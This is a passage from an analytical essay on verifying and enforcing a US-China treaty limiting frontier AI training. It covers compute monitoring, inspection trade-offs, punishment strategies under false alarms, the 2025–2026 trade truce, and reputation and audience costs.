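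New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. This mostly helps Washington and its partners, but they would still need Chinese cooperation to count the chips that SMIC makes in China.

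Analysts can recognise large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities by how many H100s each could hold. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.

| Size in H100s | Power | Outside signs | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly |
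| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None; fits in a 12-metre container | No |

In one test, a computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Power records could help, but only if the electricity company cooperates. They could also cause false alarms, because a cryptocurrency mine has much the same steady demand for power as a data centre.

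These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though 100,000 would be difficult. A state might also hide a data centre on the seabed, and according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated whether other states could detect one there.

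How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the lowest threshold in a month but would need about 80 years to pass the highest. A cluster of 10,000 would need three days for the lowest and eight years for the highest. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, so a limit would have to fall over time to give the same protection.

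Algorithmic research is very hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes the research easier to detect.

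Each side can also test the models the other publishes. An unexplained jump in ability could come from a secret training run or from a better algorithm that broke no rule. Models that a laboratory keeps private provide no such evidence.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a rival is unlikely to gain reliable, continuing knowledge of the work inside a data centre, even through spies and cyberattacks. They see unilateral monitoring mainly as a way to catch false or incomplete declarations.

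### What inspectors would learn by accident

If governments cannot see enough from outside, they could let each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that most attempts at arms control fail at this step.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or arming too. The first state decides how far to open itself to inspection. It must reveal enough for the other to detect cheating, but not so much that the other would rather break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or win an arms race. If detecting cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

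In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond. If inspectors notice cheating the moment it starts, the cheater gets no further ahead than it would have without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming as long as they comply.

The result holds only if inspectors with enough access could see everything, which is doubtful for AI research that needs only eight chips. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain.

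Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this false alarm contributed to the war of 2003.

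Between the world wars, the great powers faced the same trade-off. They limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how badly prepared it was for war.

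During the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The trade-off looks severe for AI. A data centre may contain a company's most valuable models and training methods along with its customers' secrets, so an inspector could learn how to catch up as well as how to attack. An American laboratory with better algorithms has more to lose from inspectors learning its methods. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal more in a closed society, where less is already public, which gives China more to fear from general exposure. Even a list of addresses is sensitive if the other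 side might bomb or hack the sites on it. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, which would make later inspections less threatening.

### Military and civilian AI look alike

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AGI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two features. Military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable, so a state can hide cheating by disguising one as the other. AI is also spreading through both the economy and the armed forces, so a state that let inspectors look closely enough to tell military AI from civilian AI would expose its industrial and military secrets.

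Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for military systems, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from governments, access to markets otherwise closed to them, and help with compliance costs.

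Standards for watermarking military AI systems could help with rules about weapons, but they would do little for a limit on training. A model that can automate AI research or escape its makers' control is dangerous whether a bank or an army owns it. The standards also leave a gap, because a system without a watermark could still be military.

Rules about weapons are hard to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that states could check compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious work. The November pledge on human involvement in military decisions probably belongs in this category.

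### Checking the rules without seeing the secrets

Harack and colleagues are much more optimistic about data centres. They think states cannot yet verify rules about the computations run there, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries use the same technology for secret work.

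Their proposal resembles the missile sensor, in that the inspecting side would learn whether the other had complied and little else. It has three steps:

1. Equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment to the data it handles. This is a short code that does not reveal the data but that the owner could not later match with different data.
2. The owner sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there check that the data match the code.
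3. The same computers test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

Some advanced AI chips can already produce such commitments, but a government would have to trust the chip and its maker. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a second method that uses separate network devices simple enough for both sides to inspect. Engineers might develop these devices within months, whereas new chip features would take years to reach enough data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would be monitored instead of individual chips.

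Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could rely on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if both states let them in. They say that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that wider access can often make up for missing technology. But wider access also worsens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

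Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside communication, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the restriction without reading any code.

For research, Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, AI systems that search a laboratory's code for forbidden work, and auditors stationed in the leading companies. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the field, so monitoring them is at least conceivable. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That may be reasonable for companies and academics, who fear prosecution, but we can infer little from it about a secret project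 run by the government that is supposed to enforce the ban. If AI systems come to do most of the research, there will be fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle.

None of these studies gives values of α and β for a complete system. Researchers mostly judge whether a method would work, might work or would fail. Nuclear inspectors have a clearer standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That rate would be more than enough in the running example, even if a cheater kept a lasting lead. But nobody knows whether AI inspectors could reach it or how many false alarms they would raise.

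What lies outside the declared sites is the hardest to estimate. Harack and colleagues point out that the number of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors account for reduces the largest possible secret project. If 10,000 H100s were missing, a cheater would still need eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations. If a million were missing and one state had somehow gathered them all, it could exceed that limit in a month.

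## Retaliation that deters without ending the agreement

Grim trigger is a poor rule for governments that will sometimes see cheating where there was none, because the first false alarm starts a race that never ends. A milder response does less damage when the alarm is false, but it also deters cheating less, and the injured state may not want to carry it out.

### How long to suspend the agreement

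Suppose both states respond to an alarm by suspending the agreement and racing for a fixed number of periods, then return to restraint. If detection is perfect, a cheater in the running example gains 0.7 once and loses 1.5 in each period of the suspension. A one-period suspension deters cheating if δ is at least 0.47. Two periods lower that threshold to 0.35, and permanent racing lowers it only to 0.32.

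Longer suspensions help more when detection is poor. Let L be the total cost of a suspension to a state, counted from the period in which it begins. With α as the false-alarm rate and β as the detection rate, restraint holds if

T − M ≤ δ(β − α)L.

The table uses a δ of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Length of suspension | Cost of one suspension (L) | Detection needed | Value of the agreement per period |
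|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.4 | 59% | 2.44 |
| 2 periods | 2.6 | 35% | 2.38 |
| 5 periods | 5.2 | 20% | 2.27 |
| 10 periods | 7.6 | 15% | 2.16 |
| Permanent | 10.3 | 13% | 2.03 |

If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating. Each state then loses 0.12 per period to false alarms, compared with 0.47 under permanent punishment. A longer suspension would increase that loss without preventing any more cheating.

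A short suspension does not deter cheating if the cheater keeps its lead. If the lead gives the cheater 1.8 per period during the suspension, one period of racing lowers its payoff by only about 0.63 (the 0.7 it gives up, discounted by a δ of 0.9). That is less than it gained by cheating, so even certain detection would not deter it. The suspension would have to last longer, or the other state would have to catch up before the suspension ended.

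### How one mistake becomes a feud

Under tit for tat, each player copies the other's last move, so punishment stops soon after the cheating does and the players don't have to agree on its length. The political scientist Robert Axelrod describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how tit for tat won a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against thirteen other entries and a program that moved at random. It then won a second tournament with 62 entries, according to Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*.

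The players in those tournaments saw each other's moves without error. Two states using tit for tat do much worse once either can misread the other. In the table, both states have been holding back when Washington gets a false alarm.

| Period | United States | China | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | Washington wrongly concludes that China raced |
| 2 | Races | Holds back | Washington answers the breach it thinks it saw |
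| 3 | Holds back | Races | Beijing answers the American breach, while Washington copies China's restraint in period 2 |
| 4 | Races | Holds back | Washington answers the Chinese breach of period 3 |
| 5 | Holds back | Races | The pattern repeats |

Each state now alternates between 3.2 and 0.6, an average of 1.9 instead of 2.5. A second mistake might restore mutual restraint, but it might also start both states racing until another mistake occurs. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, the two states spend a quarter of their time both holding back, a quarter both racing and half taking turns, for a long-run average of about 1.8 each. Rarer mistakes delay this outcome but do not change the average.

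Generous tit for tat ends a cycle of reprisals because each state sometimes overlooks an apparent breach. If each side overlooks one in three, a false alarm leads to two reprisals on average, and to none in a third of cases.

Generosity has a limit, because a cheater may also benefit from it. A state that cheats once and then accepts its punishment gains T − M, and loses M − S if the other side retaliates. If g is the chance that the other side overlooks the breach, cheating does not pay as long as

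δ(1 − g)(M − S) ≥ T − M.

With a δ of 0.9 and perfect detection, each state could overlook up to 59 percent of breaches. If it detects only half of them and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it can overlook only about a tenth of its alarms. Poor intelligence therefore increases a government's need to forgive while reducing how often it can do so.

Under contrite tit for tat, a state that breaks the agreement by mistake accepts one reprisal without answering it, and both sides then return to restraint. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to errors, and contrition works even better when they have. A third rule, which switches moves whenever the last payoff was low, was not robust.

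Contrition helps only if the state at fault knows it made a mistake. A government could apologise and accept a reprisal after learning that one of its laboratories had exceeded a limit without permission. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list such failures of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. But in the feud above, Washington believes it is the victim. It would stop retaliating only if Beijing could show that the alarm was false, which is another reason to let both sides see the same inspection results.

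### What people do when moves can go wrong

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that people also cooperate less when errors occur and their partner follows strict tit for tat. A larger experiment shows which responses people choose for themselves and which benefit them.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another. In the main versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had changed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's hostile move was deliberate. Cooperating cost a player a fixed amount and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the version. In the running example, the gain from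 cooperation relative to the gain from cheating falls between its values in the last two versions.

Once players had some experience, they cooperated in 32 percent of rounds in the version with the smallest benefit, which has no cooperative equilibrium, and in 49 to 61 percent in the other versions. In those other versions, about two-thirds of players kept cooperating after a partner's first hostile move, compared with 42 percent in a version without errors.

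The table shows how many points several strategies would earn per game against the mix of strategies that people used.

| Strategy | Benefit 2 times the cost | Benefit 2.5 times | Benefit 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit for tat | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit for two tats (retaliate after two hostile moves in a row) | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
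| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |

Grim trigger does clearly worse than the milder strategies when cooperation is worth a lot. Surprisingly, the strategy in the last row does about as well as the forgiving ones, even though it never forgives. Waiting before retaliating seems to matter at least as much as keeping the punishment short. However, the games averaged only eight rounds, so even a "permanent" punishment ended soon.

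Strict tit for tat also did nearly as well as its more lenient version, so the feud in the earlier table may do less harm in a mixed group than between two states that both follow the rule exactly. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that another team repeated the experiment successfully.

Forgiving governments might be riskier than forgiving these players. A state facing tit for two tats could race every second period without being punished, earning an average of 2.85 in the running example. Fudenberg and colleagues found that, in the two versions with the largest benefits, a player who opened with one hostile move and then followed tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than anyone did, but nobody seems to have tried it. An intelligence agency with months to study the other side's habits might well find such a strategy.

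Cooperation also depended on the error rate. People cooperated about as often when the computer reversed one move in sixteen (82 percent of rounds) as when there were no errors (78 percent), but cooperation fell to 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. So an inspection system doesn't need to be perfect, though frequent false alarms would probably damage an agreement even between patient governments.

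### What a matching response would look like in AI

Two states with an AI agreement could choose among several responses, from mild to severe.

| Response | When it might fit | How easily the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and an inspection | An unexplained alarm | Nothing to reverse |
| Suspend the exchange of data | A refusal to explain | Easily, but the records would have a gap |
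| Resume training up to the level of the breach | A confirmed breach of known size | Not at all, once the new model exists |
| Lift the cap on compute | Repeated or very large breaches | Only by switching off chips |
| Withdraw | A breach that leaves the agreement worthless | Only by negotiating again |

Some writers also propose sabotage or force as a last resort.

Asking about a suspected breach before retaliating has few drawbacks and gives an innocent state the chance to clear itself. Suspending data sharing in response lowers the chance that either side will detect further breaches. When the United States did this after Russia stopped supplying data under New START, it did little harm because satellites could still count missiles. It would do more harm in AI, where each side may need the other's records to know what a data centre is doing.

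Resuming training up to the level of the breach comes closest to tit for tat. It removes the cheater's advantage without abandoning every limit, but it requires the injured state to know how large the breach was.

Arms races pose the same difficulty. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), simulated one in which each state chooses how many weapons to add, not just whether to cooperate. A state using plain reciprocity matches its rival's last change, while one using "cautious reciprocity" answers a cooperative step with a smaller one. If both states have been adding 100 missiles a year and one cuts back to 60, the cautious state cuts back only to 80. This protects a state that doubts its rival's sincerity, but it slows the reduction.

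States must see each other's moves fairly accurately for any of this to work. The simulation includes some bias in perception, and Downs and Rocke note that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. Under exact matching, bias compounds. If each state overestimates the other's additions by 10 percent and matches what it thinks it saw, the additions grow by 10 percent at every exchange and more than double after eight.

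Errors about AI could be much larger than 10 percent. If inspectors found a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, they might not know whether it had been training a model for three days or eight months, an eighty-fold difference in computation. If Washington assumed eight months and Beijing knew it was three days, a training run that Washington meant as a match would look to Beijing like a breach eighty times the size of its own. And if the cheater's advantage came from a better algorithm, the amount of computation would be a poor measure of how far ahead it was.

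The injured state also cannot restore the situation that existed before the breach. The Soviet Union could demolish its radar at Krasnoyarsk in front of witnesses, but a government that promises to delete a model could keep a copy. If the injured state responds by building an equally capable model, both sides will have more dangerous technology than the agreement allowed. Several such exchanges could remove most of the safety the limit was meant to provide, even if every response was proportionate.

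### Whether a state would carry out its threat

A threat to resume the race works only if R exceeds S, as it does in the running example. Gan breaks this comparison into its parts. A state will restart if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe with one racer and with two. Z is the value of control over AI, χ is the share of control the state expects in a race, and Y is the value of survival without control. Racing reduces the state's payoff by c, and pausing reduces it by d.

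In the running example, racing recovers 1.2 and adds 0.8 in cost and danger, so the threat is believable by a margin of 0.4.

That margin disappears if the risk from two racers rises from 40 to 53 percent and everything else stays the same, or if the injured state expects less than a third of the control in a race. A state that has already fallen far behind may therefore have nothing to gain by answering a breach, and the state ahead would know this.

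In Gan's high-risk scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, racing would recover only 0.4 and lose 0.6, even before counting any added danger. The leading country's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. Gan finds that until then, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because the leading country would not respond even if it caught the cheater.

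In Gan's game, the injured state can only join a full race or keep waiting. A smaller response might be believable earlier. Training one model to match the level reached in the breach should be cheaper and less dangerous than racing without limits, though it would still add some risk. Penalties outside AI, such as tariffs, would not directly add to that risk.

### The temptation to forgive at once

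Even when R exceeds S, the injured state may prefer a third option, which is to forget the breach and resume mutual restraint immediately. Suppose China cheats and the two states start a five-period suspension, in which each gets 1.0 per period. If Beijing then proposed this option, Washington would gain 1.5 per period by agreeing. If Beijing expects Washington to agree, the threat of suspension won't deter it from cheating.

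Strict tit for tat has the same weakness. With a δ of 0.9, forgiving a single breach and returning to restraint is worth 25 to the injured state, while retaliating and starting a feud is worth about 19.7. After a breach, when the rule is needed, both states would be better off ignoring it.

The solution is a punishment that benefits the injured state. Under contrite tit for tat, the cheater holds back for one period while the other state races. The injured state gets 3.2 in that period instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheater gets 0.6 instead of 2.5, a loss that offsets its earlier gain of 0.7 if δ is at least 0.37. It accepts the punishment because resisting would bring 1.0 now but only delay the period in which it gets 0.6.

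In an AI agreement, the injured state would train up to the level of the breach while the violator stayed paused. But both governments would have to agree on who had cheated. After a false alarm, an innocent state would have to accept the punishment or persuade the other that it had done nothing wrong. If each accused the other, neither would agree to pause.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), a study of treaties on shared resources, the economist Scott Barrett points out that the folk theorem about patient players assumes the parties cannot renegotiate their punishments. Governments can renegotiate, and with three or more countries this may make full cooperation impossible, because the countries responsible for punishing a cheater would also suffer and would prefer to make a new deal. The result does not apply to two countries, as the example of contrite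 tit for tat suggests.

This favors an agreement between only the United States and China, but the problem returns if other countries become able to build dangerous AI and join the agreement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties that can survive renegotiation achieve little when many countries share a resource.

Barrett's work also supports the suspicion that lasting treaties tend to be shallow. A stricter limit needs a harsher punishment, which usually harms the punisher more, so the threat is harder to believe. Cooperation can therefore be hardest to enforce where it would do the most good. Barrett advises negotiators to ask what they could enforce before they discuss targets, and criticises those who drafted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for doing the opposite.

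The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better penalty. Its members can restrict trade with countries that stay outside. They had their own reason to do so, because production might otherwise have moved to those countries. When Russia threatened not to comply, the members threatened to restrict its trade, and the threat worked.

But the other side must also believe that it will escape a penalty by complying, which is harder to believe when the state threatening the penalty already wants to impose it. Washington could easily threaten China with tighter chip controls because it already favours them, but it would have more trouble convincing Beijing that compliance would prevent them.

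### The trade truce of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China recently tested reciprocal threats in trade. In April 2025, President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in several steps. China answered each step until the new American tariffs reached 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. In May, the two governments met in Geneva and cut their tariffs to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days.

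Each country soon accused the other of breaking the deal. Washington complained that China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, while Beijing objected to new American measures against Chinese chips. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up the licences, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in July.

The next round began in late September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and the next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for the same period and cut one of its tariffs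 by ten percentage points. Both countries also suspended the port fees they had imposed on each other's ships.

The truce has held in part. Fortune reported that in September 2026 the two leaders extended it by two months and promised to keep working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. A joint Board of Trade had begun work that week. But almost a year after the meeting in South Korea, Washington was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". It evidently preferred an imperfect truce to renewed retaliation. Washington tightened chip controls in November, and the leaders still met in Shenzhen three days later.

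This record resembles lenient tit for tat more than grim trigger. Both governments retaliated quickly but stopped when they got something in return, and they tolerated some disputed conduct afterwards. They suspended their strongest measures instead of repealing them, so each could threaten to reinstate them.

Retaliating without ending the agreement was easier in trade than it would be in AI. Both sides announced their tariff rates publicly, and each could return to its earlier position by cancelling a measure. A tariff hurts the country that imposes it, but it does not create a model that someone might copy or lose control of. Delayed rare-earth licences are closer to an AI breach, because officials can blame paperwork for a deliberate restriction. These delays are also the part of the truce that has caused lasting complaints.

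The two governments could use trade penalties to enforce an AI agreement, especially in the early months, when a threat to resume a very dangerous race would not be believable. The penalties would have to hurt a cheater more than it expected to gain from its lead. They would weaken over time as the United States found other sources of rare earths and China made more of its own chips. Because each government already relies on these threats to restrain the other's trade policy, a tariff dispute could use up the penalties that were supposed to protect the AI agreement.

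## Reputation and political costs at home

A government that breaks an AI agreement may face penalties besides retaliation by the injured state. Other states may trust it less, which is a loss of reputation. Citizens or colleagues may also turn against a leader who broke a public promise, which political scientists call an audience cost. Either penalty could help sustain restraint where retaliation is too weak or too dangerous to use.

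### How a breach could raise the price of later deals

The legal scholar Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that a state can get more in return for its promises if others believe them. A state known for cheating might have to accept more inspectors, make the first concession, or go without a deal.

Compliance doesn't always build a reputation. In Guzman's example, Iceland and Lesotho would gain no reputation by keeping a promise not to invade each other, because neither would have invaded anyway. Observers change their minds about a state only when it surprises them. In Guzman's model, they expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it gives up no more than some amount X by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y.

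In the running example, a state that holds back gives up 0.7 per period (T − M). Suppose X is 1.0 and Y is 0.4, so that 0.7 falls between them. A well-regarded state that raced would damage its reputation, and a distrusted state that held back would improve its own. But if T rose from 3.2 to 4.0, a state would give up 1.5 by holding back, which is more than either X or Y. Observers would then expect even the well-regarded state to race, so it would lose no reputation by doing so. A larger prize therefore makes cheating more tempting and can also remove the reputational penalty for it.

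Where the penalty applies, it can replace some of the retaliation. The one-period suspension in the earlier table deterred cheating only if inspectors caught at least 59 percent of breaches. If an alarm also reduced the suspected state's payoff from other deals by 1.2, a detection rate of 35 percent would be enough.

Guzman regards reputation as one influence among many, and one that strong enough incentives will override. The legal scholar Brewster thinks even this account leaves important gaps in explaining how a state's reputation could sustain much compliance. One difficulty is that the damage to a state's reputation may affect only the successors of the leaders who chose to cheat.

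### Whether governments judge each other by past conduct

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has many reputations. For example, NATO officials knew that the United States was behind on its UN dues, but they did not conclude that it would stop paying its NATO bills. On this view, a breach casts doubt only on agreements exposed to similar changes in cost that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

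Washington could infer little from slow Chinese rare-earth licensing about whether Beijing would keep a limit on AI training, because the training limit would matter far more to Beijing. Breaking the AI limit could do wider damage to a state's reputation, since a state that breaks a very valuable agreement might also break lesser ones. But the breach would be weak evidence about agreements that involve no comparable temptation. Downs and Jones expect reputation to work best in trade and security, and to protect powerful partners more than weak ones, but they consider its effect modest in most cases.

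In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that governments explain a rival's unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by its circumstances. If so, a rival can earn a reputation for hostility but hardly one for good faith. American officials might decide that China stayed under a cap on training only because it lacked the chips to exceed it, but they would call China dishonest if it went over.

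Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), arguing that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and largely ignore its record. During the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines and let them pass. Western officials still took the later threats seriously, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

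Mercer and Press both studied reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight, which differ from reputations for keeping promises. If governments judge promises the same way they judge resolve, however, Washington would consider only whether China gains by cheating now. Reputation would then not strengthen an agreement beyond what the payoffs and inspections already do.

A breach might also hurt a state that has no further treaties to negotiate. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that breaking international law can lead other states to see the violator as a security threat. A proven Chinese breach might persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more chipmaking equipment, while an American one might make them less willing to keep their existing restrictions.

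### What a leader pays for a broken commitment

The theory of audience costs began as an account of threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this loss, the audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on. A bluffing leader therefore has reason to stop early, so one who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. Escalation may also make the loss so large that even a leader who began by bluffing would rather fight than back down. An opponent that sees this will give way, unless its own escalation has put it in the same position. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals because their leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences.

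A public promise of restraint could work similarly. If the other side exposed half of all breaches, a leader would have to expect a political loss of at least 1.4 from exposure to cancel the 0.7 gained by cheating. Voters would presumably forgive a leader for racing after the other side had already broken the agreement. Large enough audience costs in both countries would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

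*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out. American survey respondents read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to send troops and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group.

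Later researchers have questioned what those 16 points measure. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) point out that people may punish a president for being inconsistent or for having made the threat at all, and they call the second penalty a belligerence cost. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* finds that the largest part of the penalty is for seeming incompetent by failing to get the result people wanted. A leader who broke a promise of restraint would escape the belligerence cost, since the promise threatened nobody, and might look competent if breaking it produced a lead in AI.

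Evidence from real crises is weaker still. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to avoid these costs. Citizens cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words, and in no case did a dovish public punish a leader for an empty threat. The record may understate audience costs, because leaders who fear them avoid commitments they might break. But Snyder and Borghard also found that authoritarian governments do not see democratic threats as audience-cost theory assumes. Beijing might therefore doubt that fear of voters would hold a president to an AI agreement.

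### Breaking a promise to hold back

The closest experimental parallel to breaking an AI limit is *Backing Out or Backing In?*, for which Levy, McKoy and colleagues surveyed 2,226 Americans online in 2014. They used Tomz's invasion scenario but added a president who promised to stay out and then sent troops. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed.

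| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops lost 12 points compared with one who threatened to send troops and did. A president who made an empty threat lost 22 points compared with one who stayed out from the start. The penalty for the broken promise almost disappeared when the president cited new information, which is a serious weakness for an AI agreement. A president who wanted to race could cite secret intelligence that China was cheating, and voters could not check the claim.

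Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Opinion may have changed in the seven years between the two surveys, or the original result may have been due to chance.

People with firm views on a policy also seem to care less about consistency. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) asked Americans about a leader who had imposed trade barriers, and told some of them that the barriers broke an earlier agreement. Learning this substantially reduced approval only among respondents who had no opinion on trade. In a follow-up experiment, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law influenced people more than the inconsistency did. If a leader broke an AI agreement, most of the opposition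 would probably come from citizens who already wanted restraint, and little from those who wanted to race.

None of these penalties applies while a breach stays secret. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy is going. An American newspaper could expose a training project that the US government had hidden. If Washington exposed a Chinese project, Beijing could censor the report or call it a fabrication, and few Chinese citizens could judge who was right.

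### Audiences in China

Elites, as well as voters, can remove a leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats also face audience costs if members of the elite can coordinate to punish them and foreign governments can see that this might happen. She analyzed military disputes and found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies.

It is doubtful that Xi faces an elite able to punish him. He has removed many senior officials and generals, and outsiders know little about what those who remain could do together. Even if party leaders could punish Xi for breaking an AI agreement, Washington might not see enough of Chinese politics to rely on that threat.

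Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese nationalism, found that Beijing can also show resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, which are risky because protesters may turn on the government and because stopping them looks unpatriotic. In 1999, the government let crowds demonstrate after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented protests and so kept more room to compromise. Nationalist protests help Beijing commit to a tough position. A promise to restrain Chinese AI would be nearly the opposite of a tough position, and protesters might well accuse the government of giving in to Washington.

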